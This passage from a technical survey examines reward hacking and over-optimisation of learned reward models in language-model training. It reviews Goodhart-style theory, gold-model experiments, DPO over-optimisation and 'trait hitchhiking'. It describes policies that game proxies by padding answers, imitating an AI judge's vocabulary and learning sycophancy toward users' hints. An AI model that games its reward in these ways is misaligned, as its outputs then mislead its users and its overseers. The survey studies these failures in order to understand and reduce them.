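*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines hackability more narrowly: a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable. The three-output proxy is hackable even under this narrower definition, since its optimum has a true reward of 0.40 and the reference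 policy has 0.743.

### The geometry of the turning point

Training may not make a harmful change even when one exists. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains when it does, for agents with a finite number of states and actions. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies without randomness. Optimisation moves through this polytope in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

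Suppose a policy can mix three kinds of answer: empty ones (quality 0, length 0), short good ones (quality 3, length 0) and padded ones (quality 0, length 9). Its average quality and length then lie in the triangle between these three points. The true reward is quality, while the proxy puts a weight of 0.70 on quality and 0.30 on length. Steepest ascent on the proxy from the empty corner raises both rewards until it reaches the opposite side, at a quality of 2.6 and a length of 1.1. It then follows that side towards the padded answers, gaining three units of length for each unit of quality lost. Along the way, the proxy rises from 2.2 to 2.7 and the true reward falls from 2.6 to 0.

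In this case a better-conditioned fit would help a lot. After 60 steps of gradient descent, the weights were 0.89 on quality and 0.11 on length, and with those weights the policy turns the other way at the side of the triangle and ends at the short good answers. The remaining error does no damage until the weight on length reaches a third of the weight on quality, but just above that threshold the policy ends at the lowest-quality answer in the triangle. If the labellers' own judgements put 0.70 on quality and 0.30 on length, they are already above the threshold, so finishing the fit leads to padding.

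Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall. They used small simulated environments, such as grids and environments with randomly generated transitions between states. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and used mixtures of the two as proxies. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of 30,400 results, so a wrong proxy usually did not produce a turning point. That figure counts any fall, however small, and depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

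They also derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. The triangle suggests how such a rule can work. The developer must know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Moving in a direction is safe as long as its angle to the proxy, plus that largest angle, stays below 90 degrees. The weights 0.70 and 0.30 are 23 degrees from the true ones. If that is the largest possible angle, the first stretch is safe because it follows the proxy exactly. The side of the triangle is at 85 degrees to the proxy, which brings the total to 108, so the policy should stop when it reaches the side.

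### Omitted attributes and scarce resources

The far side of the triangle works like a budget, because more length leaves less room for quality. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses budgets in general. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. An agent receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it increases the proxy for as long as it can.

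Their example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero.

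Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also give an exact condition for the loss in overall value to become arbitrarily large. For any level of overall value, the feasible states that reach it must form a bounded set, which roughly means that no amount of one attribute can make up for ever greater losses in another. When this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising any fixed proxy pushes overall value below any chosen level.

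Conditioning does not affect this result. The omitted attribute has a weight of zero by construction, and a faster or more precise fit changes only the weights on the others. The theorem's assumptions are open to question, however. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it may underweight an attribute but seldom omits one completely. The theorem also requires optimisation to run to completion and the omitted attribute to compete for resources with the measured ones. If making an answer accurate were also the easiest way to make it clear, a proxy for clarity alone could do little harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a proxy which refers to the full state, or one that people revise at intervals, can avoid the loss.

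### Low average error, high regret

A reward model can include every relevant feature, have a small average error and still produce a bad policy. Suppose its average absolute error is 0.01 points on new answers drawn from the training distribution. A single answer that appears 0.5% of the time could account for all of that error if its score is off by 2 points. If that answer is bad but the error gives it the highest score, a policy that maximises the score will choose it.

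Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy. For a given environment and data distribution, a sufficiently small error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions allow a reward model to stay within that error and still lead to high regret. Penalising departures from the reference policy does not, in general, remove the problem.

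Whether better conditioning helps here depends on whether it means changing the data or the optimiser. If each answer has its own feature, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance are roughly the answers' shares of the dataset, so a rare answer corresponds to a direction with a small eigenvalue. Labelling rare answers more often reduces the error that can go unnoticed on them, but preconditioning the optimiser does not. The theorem describes a worst case in which the error falls where it does most harm, and it doesn't show that this happens in trained networks.

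In tasks with several steps, even a small error in the proxy can cause failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pursue a final goal worth M points or wait at an intermediate step that helps it get there. The proxy is correct everywhere except at the intermediate step, where it gives M/20. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can score again. If that takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns about M/100 per step on average, while staying at the intermediate step earns M/20 per step, so the agent stays there permanently. A labeller who gives a little credit for a useful step can therefore cause this failure, even if the learned reward fits the labeller's judgements perfectly.

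### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits how often a policy can give rare answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this limit fails to contain large errors on those answers if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

For example, suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. Under the reference policy, one in a billion answers then has an error above 1,000. A policy that raises this to one in a thousand has an average proxy reward about 1.5 points higher, at a divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, it could add at most 0.16 points at that divergence. If the policy instead gives one in a million answers an error above a million, the gain is the same 1.5 points, but the divergence is only 0.00003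 nats. The average proxy reward can therefore rise without limit as the divergence goes to zero, while the quality of almost every answer stays the same.

Making a heavy-tailed error smaller doesn't help, because scaling it down leaves it heavy-tailed. In a linear reward, the error is (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀφ. If one feature is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, even a slight error in its weight makes the proxy's error heavy-tailed. If all the features are bounded, the error is bounded too, whatever the condition number. Limiting the reward's range is thus a more direct remedy than improving the fit. Kwa and colleagues point out that this has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with a trading system whose rare large gains and losses matter most.

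The scores of two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked light-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normal, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none that would help much. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Still, these results make the heavy-tailed failure an unlikely explanation for over-optimisation of models like these.

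Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the true reward grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. Gao and colleagues measured falls in true reward, most likely because the error was not independent of it. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. But almost all answers with extremely high proxy scores have a true reward of at most 1, because large errors produce such scores much more often than high true reward does.

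Maier and colleagues summarise later theorems by other researchers that compare the two tails directly. In the families of distributions studied so far, optimisation remains useful if the true reward has the heavier tail, and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the reward's. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, since errors can grow along any dimension that the proxy does not constrain. This is a conjecture about a quantity nobody can measure, and the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found are some evidence against it.

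### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes rather than the actions that led to them. They compare two baselines. A policy chosen at random is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over because its controller is untrained. Perfect optimisation of a random reward is far worse, because the agent can rearrange the world and has no reason to keep anything people value. They call an average true reward catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between these baselines.

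To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ v).

Here p is the largest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The number v is slightly above the average true reward from optimising a random reward, and the KL divergence is between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V† and v. The first factor is large because most outcomes are impossible in the actual environment, so a designer has to identify acceptable alternatives for many cases. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = 10⁻⁹, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, while one human comparison supplies at most one bit.

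This is a limit on the information in the comparisons, so no optimiser can overcome it. Choosing more informative pairs brings the information from each comparison closer to the maximum of one bit.

The theorem assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome does not help predict that of any other, but reward models rely on such predictions to generalise. If the true reward were linear in 4,096 known features, 16 bits per weight would specify it in about 66,000 bits, however many outcomes there were. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the amount of information required stays about as large because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the extension still assumes that rewards in different groups are unrelated. Whether the theorem describes real systems depends mainly on how compactly people's values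 can be expressed in features that a model can learn.

The same paper makes a case for limiting capability. Suppose a penalty keeps the agent close to the best policies that use no information about the environment or the true reward. If some of these policies are better than others, for any positive amount of information there is a proxy and a strength of optimisation that does better than all of them on average. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a useful middle range exists for some proxy, but not that a given proxy has one or where it lies. They add that constraints limit how much good a system can do, and suggest that agents could keep learning people's preferences while they act, for instance by asking about outcomes whose value is uncertain. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

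Maier and colleagues also want a limit on optimisation because, they argue, nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. In the three-output example, any β above about 0.008 gives a higher average true value than no optimisation. But as the true value falls by half from its peak to its lowest point, the average proxy score rises only from 0.62 to 0.64, so a developer could not detect the fall from those scores.

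## Experiments with a reward model in place of the human

Nobody can observe the true reward while a real policy trains, so a fall in it can go unnoticed. People could judge the outputs at every stage, but Gao and colleagues point out that the effects are small and that fitting a curve to them would take very many labels. In 2022 they replaced the people with a gold reward model, and most later experiments follow their design. The gold model labels the comparisons, a proxy learns from these labels, and a policy or a sampling procedure then optimises the proxy. The gold model also scores the results, and because it produced the labels, its score is the true reward by definition. Measuring the true reward then takes only computing time.

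### What the design leaves out

A gold model's preferences are always consistent. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, because labels drawn at random from the gold model's probabilities had given noisier results. Error-free labels show only which of two answers scored higher, not by how much, so the proxies' scores were on the wrong scale. Gao and colleagues rescaled them afterwards to match the gold model's probabilities.

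The design also removes labeller error, which may matter more. In an earlier example, labellers gave credit for citations they had never checked, so even a reward model that fit their choices perfectly was wrong. With a gold model, the labels and the true reward agree by construction, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. These experiments can show the effects of a proxy that fits its labels imperfectly, but not the effects of mistaken labels.

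Gold models also have faults. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes that let in water and damage vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge, but the gold model shares the proxy's mistake and so scores the change as an improvement.

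Such faults can distort a study of several proxies. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) suppose that a gold score equals real quality plus independent noise with variance τ². Measuring the proxies' errors against this score adds τ² to every entry of the errors' covariance matrix, which makes the noise indistinguishable from an error that all the proxies share. A second gold model with independent errors would expose the noise. But when they compared two judges from different model families, the rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An apparent improvement on open-ended prompts may therefore depend on which judge replaces the human.

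That matrix describes judges' errors, not the features of a reward model. None of the experiments below tests conditioning, because none measured the eigenvalues of the feature covariance or varied them deliberately. Some changed which outputs the gold model labelled, which alters the feature covariance by an unknown amount. Others changed only the number of comparisons or the model size.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

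Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion, all of them built like GPT-3. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% were held out for validation. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters was then optimised in one of two ways: by PPO, or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d = √KL, and scores measured from the initial policy's average, the gold score followed

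best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and gets back there at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone is not strong evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has better support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start, where its slope would be infinite.

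The normal model described earlier predicts a true gain proportional to d with no turning point, so it accounts for the α term in the best-of-n formula but not for β. Gao and colleagues interpret the two terms similarly. They think α is smaller than the slope of the proxy score because of noise, which uses up part of the optimisation without reversing the gain. They attribute β mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, for which proxy scores no longer track gold scores. This interpretation is based on fitted curves, and they did not measure the features of those outputs.

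Larger proxies were more robust to over-optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew, which raises the peak gold score and moves it to a larger divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

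More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A further test separated the effect of the number of comparisons from that of the number of training steps.

| Training data | Passes over the data | Validation loss (chance = 0.693) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
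| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The second and third proxies trained for the same number of steps. Repeating the small dataset did not change the gold score after optimisation, while four times as much data raised it substantially. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to testing whether unfinished fitting causes the errors, and the result favours a shortage of data as the cause. It doesn't rule out errors along directions that gradient descent learns slowly. Along a direction whose eigenvalue is a ten-thousandth of the largest, gradient descent with a suitable step size learns about 1% of the weight in 100 steps and 4% in 400, so training four times as long would make little difference.

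### The KL penalty and the choice of optimiser

In theory, a KL penalty gives a policy the most proxy reward for its divergence. The policies that Gao and colleagues trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores at a given divergence than those trained without one, but no higher gold scores, so the extra proxy reward was all error. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Even their runs without a penalty were restrained, because PPO discourages each update from moving far from the latest policy.

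Reinforcement learning also needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. Divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling, but with the square of the number of steps in unpenalised reinforcement learning. A policy can also change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either reward. The same divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

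### New comparisons from the optimised policy

If the decline comes from outputs unlike the training data, labelling the optimised policy's own outputs should reduce it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. A new 70-million-parameter proxy was trained on the labels, and the 410-million-parameter policy was then trained against that proxy for 6,000 steps.

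In the first round, the gold score became negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided that the policy restarted from the original model each time. This held even when the proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement didn't require a larger dataset. The comparisons now came from a different source, which changed the feature covariance over the labelled pairs. The result supports the theory of coverage, although Wolf and colleagues did not measure which missing directions the new comparisons covered.

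The amount of data also mattered. Training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a fixed distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. That formula also implies shrinking gains from extra rounds, but it assumes that each round continues from the last policy and stops after its share of the distance. Wolf and colleagues trained for the full 6,000 steps in every round. When they continued from the last policy, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Training on a better reward model did not repair a policy that had already over-optimised an earlier one and lost much of its variety.

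### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has no separate proxy reward model, so there is no proxy score to track. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall, measured by win rate instead of a gold score. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven settings of the KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset to give the win rate. Unlike the gold model in Gao and colleagues' design, GPT-4 had not labelled the training comparisons, so a fall in win rate could reflect a difference between GPT-4 and the original labellers as well as an error in the fit.

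With a weak penalty, the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest models over-optimised almost at once, while the largest models trained with IPO hardly over-optimised. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve. The results confirm that performance rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula is right.

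Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to what the comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third. A policy that splits its probability between the first two minimises the loss, but so does one that nearly always gives the third. If every answer has its own feature, the data's covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of zero along the direction that separates the third answer from the other two. In a small simulation with a single labelled comparison, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the data.

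This is the most direct link to covariance in these experiments, but the argument treats each answer as separate. A language model's answers share features, which removes many of the undetermined directions, and Rafailov and colleagues did not measure how many remained. Wang and colleagues make the broader claim that optimisation forces a policy into the null space of its evaluator, the set of changes that do not affect the score. Such changes cannot explain a rising proxy score. The dangerous directions are those that the comparisons do not determine but the learned reward still weights.

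### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

The most detailed study of data size is Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. It asks how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. In the theoretical model, every possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Nobody knows the rewards when choosing the pairs to compare, and the reference policy doesn't know them either. However the developer uses the labels, the average gain is then at most

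σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof gives two upper limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies. First, staying within K nats of the reference policy limits the gain to σ√(2K), the square-root limit from the theory of the policy. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, for an expected gain of at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimising this over t gives the second limit, σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

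For example, suppose that one response in 100 suits a given prompt.

| Comparisons (M) | Compared responses that suit the prompt, at most | KL divergence beyond which the limit stops rising | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ |
| 30,000 | 600 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |

With 500 times as much data, the possible gain less than doubles. Each extra nat of useful divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

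Aouad and colleagues also show that a gain of this order is achievable. They choose about √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and pick the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. For large budgets the gain approaches σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}), even with random Bradley–Terry labelling errors. They describe the two limits as within a factor of √2 of each other, which is right if p is fixed and M is extremely large. But with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, log(p√(2M)) is only about 2.0. The theory then places the right KL budget between 2.0 and 8.7 nats, which is too wide a range to guide a training run.

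Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, from a different model family. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They used two methods: best-of-n, which reaches a KL divergence of about 8 nats with that many responses, and a reweighting of the sampled responses that approximates the optimal penalised policy. They did not train a policy, so the results do not include the training effects that Gao and colleagues observed.

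For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across optimisation strengths, then fitted a + b·f(M) to these scores at ten dataset sizes. With error-free labels, f(M) = √(log M) gave an R² between 0.970 and 0.992. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the alternatives compared as follows.

| Form of f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

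Growth in proportion to M or √M is clearly wrong. Choosing between √(log M) and log M is much harder, because the two are almost perfectly linearly related over this range. Tests with the larger proxies and error-free labels favoured √(log M). When the labels followed Bradley–Terry probabilities, about a third of them changed, and the R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. With these labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

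A good fit does not confirm the mechanism either. In the theory, the policy chooses among responses that appeared in the comparisons, but the experiment used new prompts, so the proxy had to generalise to unseen responses. The linear theory also predicts levelling off as M grows if a fixed number of features determines the true reward. The experiment did not compare this case, since none of the alternative formulas levels off.

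The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The variety of the features must have grown along with the amount of data, so the results show how performance grew with the dataset but do not separate the effect of coverage from that of quantity. Each response also appeared in only one pair, unlike in the all-pairs design used in the proof.

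Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling that stops rising beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats of divergence, but their theorem doesn't imply that the true reward then declines. In the achievable case it doesn't decline at all, because the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so raising the proxy raises the true reward equally on average. The main fits can't show whether the true reward declines, because they use only each proxy's highest gold score. The study also plots full best-of-n curves for four dataset sizes, but doesn't estimate where a decline begins or how large it is. It supports a law for the peak, and the evidence here for a decline beyond the peak comes from the other experiments.

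### Weights, selection and prompts

A policy can also exploit a proxy without any change to its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training the weights, selecting among samples, and revising a prompt that the system keeps using. In one production system, revising the prompt raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt imitated the judge's vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. The optimisation was wasted, but it wasn't over-optimisation because the true reward didn't fall.

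Wahi's main illustration is a calculation with five possible outputs, not an experiment with language models. Two faulty proxies score the same outputs:

| Output | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

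Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, while proxy B overrates the most common one. The optimal penalised policy, with penalties down to β = 0.05, represents weight training, and best-of-n, with n up to 4,096, represents selection. A family of policies that can shift probability only along one fixed pattern, and only up to a limit, represents prompting. The average true reward starts at 0.31.

| Method | Highest true reward, proxy A | True reward at the strongest setting, proxy A | True reward at the strongest setting, proxy B |
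|---|---|---|---|
| Weight training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, selection does best at n = 8, and at larger n it increasingly picks the worthless rare output. The limited prompting family can't concentrate on that output, so it loses almost nothing. Under proxy B, the overrated output is already common, so this limit doesn't protect the prompting family. Even choosing the sample that proxy B scores higher out of two lowers the true reward to 0.18.

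The covariance between the two rewards under the reference policy is 0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B. As in the earlier example with padded answers, it predicts only how each case begins. It doesn't depend on how well conditioned the features are, because it is a covariance between two scores.

The differences between the methods in this example depend on the chosen limits, and Wahi does not claim that real prompts behave like the one-pattern family. A second calculation shows why KL divergence can't rank the methods by risk either. Suppose there are three equally likely outputs and the proxy overrates one of them by one point. A policy 0.28 nats from the reference can move away from the overrated output, while a policy only 0.013 nats away moves towards it and so has a larger gap between proxy and true reward.

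## Experiments that follow or remove a single feature

A falling gold score shows that a policy's answers got worse, but not which of their features changed. Other experiments follow one feature through training, or subtract one from the reward and measure the effect on the other features. They show directly how features change together, although none of them varies the conditioning of the feature covariance.

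Length was an early example. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that learned rewards correlate with answer length and that policies trained on them write wordy answers. Longer answers alone do not show that a reward is faulty, because even a perfect reward lengthened answers in the two-feature example.

### The Price equation

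In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) borrow an equation from evolutionary biology to describe such side effects. They call any measurable property of a prompt and its answer a trait, with score s. A trait hitchhikes if training makes it more or less common even though the reward does not target it. In their biological example, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations he also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

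Let ω be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, so that an answer which becomes twice as likely has ω = 2. The probabilities add up to one both before and after the step, so ω has an average of 1 over the old policy's answers. Weighting those answers by ω turns an average over the old policy into an average over the new one. If s′ is an answer's trait score after the step, then

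change in average trait = average of ωs′ − average of s.

Writing s′ as s + Δs, and using the fact that ω averages 1, gives

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of ωΔs,

where the covariance and both averages are over the old policy's answers. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when the answers that gain probability have more of the trait than average. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for length, because a given text keeps its length throughout training, but an activation inside the model can change even when the text does not.

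With a penalty β of 0.65, the optimal policy changes the probabilities of the plain, thorough and padded answers from the earlier example as follows.

| Answer | Length | Probability before | Probability after | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 50% | 15% | 0.30 |
| Thorough | 1 | 40% | 55% | 1.38 |
| Padded | 5 | 10% | 30% | 3.00 |

The average length rises from 0.90 to 2.05, and the covariance of ω with length is 1.15, exactly the difference.

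### Why an exact identity is not a forecast

The two numbers had to agree because the average of the product ωs is, by definition, the new average length. For a fixed trait, the equation therefore holds for any reward and any training method. But computing ω requires the probabilities after the step, and by then the developer could measure the new average length directly. So Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes between two saved versions of a model.

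To make a forecast, we need a separate rule for ω. When β is large, the formula for the optimal policy gives ω ≈ 1 + (proxy reward − average proxy reward)/β, and the selection term becomes the first-order feature shift from the theory of the policy. The table compares forecasts from this rule with the actual changes in the three-answer example.

| Penalty β | Forecast change in quality | Actual change in quality | Forecast change in length | Actual change in length |
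|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.14 |
| 0.65 | +0.28 | +0.15 | +1.01 | +1.15 |
| 0.1 | +1.80 | −0.37 | +6.55 | +4.00 |

The forecast works well for weak optimisation but fails when optimisation is strong. At β = 0.1 it predicts a large rise in quality, beyond the maximum of 1, but quality actually falls. The rule uses the covariances under the reference policy, and the covariances change as the policy moves away from it. Forecasting a whole training run would require a further assumption about how they change, which Soubki and colleagues leave to future work.

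Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework with a similar aim. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change the cause of an unwanted trait.

### A trait the reward ignores

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a policy simple enough for exact calculation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality score, which determined its chance of earning a reward. A second score, correlated with the first to a degree γ, determined whether the answer had the trait. The reward did not depend on the trait itself.

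They trained this policy for 2,000 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. The trait became more common when γ was positive and rarer when γ was negative. The reward followed the same course in both cases, so a trait can spread even when the reward has no error in it.

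Nobody can list all of a language model's possible answers, so the calculation has to use a sample of them. In the simulation, with at least 64 sampled answers per step, the estimated change in the trait over the whole run was within about 0.005 of the true value. With fewer samples, the error was as large as 0.024.

### Hints that are right half the time

In the next experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, answered arithmetic questions with four options. In five training conditions, each prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B", which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no suggestions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the suggestion. Soubki and colleagues trained three models in each condition for 100 steps, with 16 questions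 per step and eight answers per question.

They then measured sycophancy, here meaning the tendency to follow a user's wrong suggestion. A model might choose a wrong option because it is bad at arithmetic, so they gave each of 512 test questions two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model picks a wrong option when that option is the hint, minus how often it picks the same option when the hint is a different wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

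Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. The selection terms, estimated from sampled answers and summed over all 100 steps, differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition.

The dividing line makes sense if the model initially did little better than guess. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint earns more reward if the hint is right half the time, but not if it is right only 25% of the time. The experiment is also a less pure case of hitchhiking than the simulation, because copying a good hint is itself a way to get the answer right, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make Belyaev's foxes tame.

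The reward contained no mistake, so neither an unfinished fit nor a wrong minimum can explain the result. Copying a useful hint also raised the true reward on the training questions, and it did harm only on test questions whose hints were always wrong. The prompts lacked the necessary variation, because training does little to teach a model the difference between following the hint and finding the answer if the two usually coincide.

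### Features inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also followed features of a model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which described a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a set of 32,768. Before training, they chose the five features most positively correlated with correct answers to school mathematics problems, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They then trained a model with 2 billion parameters for 20 steps, rewarding correct answers. They changed only the layers above the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero.

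Features with a positive initial correlation generally became more active and those with a negative one less active, but the correlation did not reliably predict the size or timing of the change. Most of the change happened within three to five steps, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, from about 16% in the first three steps to 63% in the last three.

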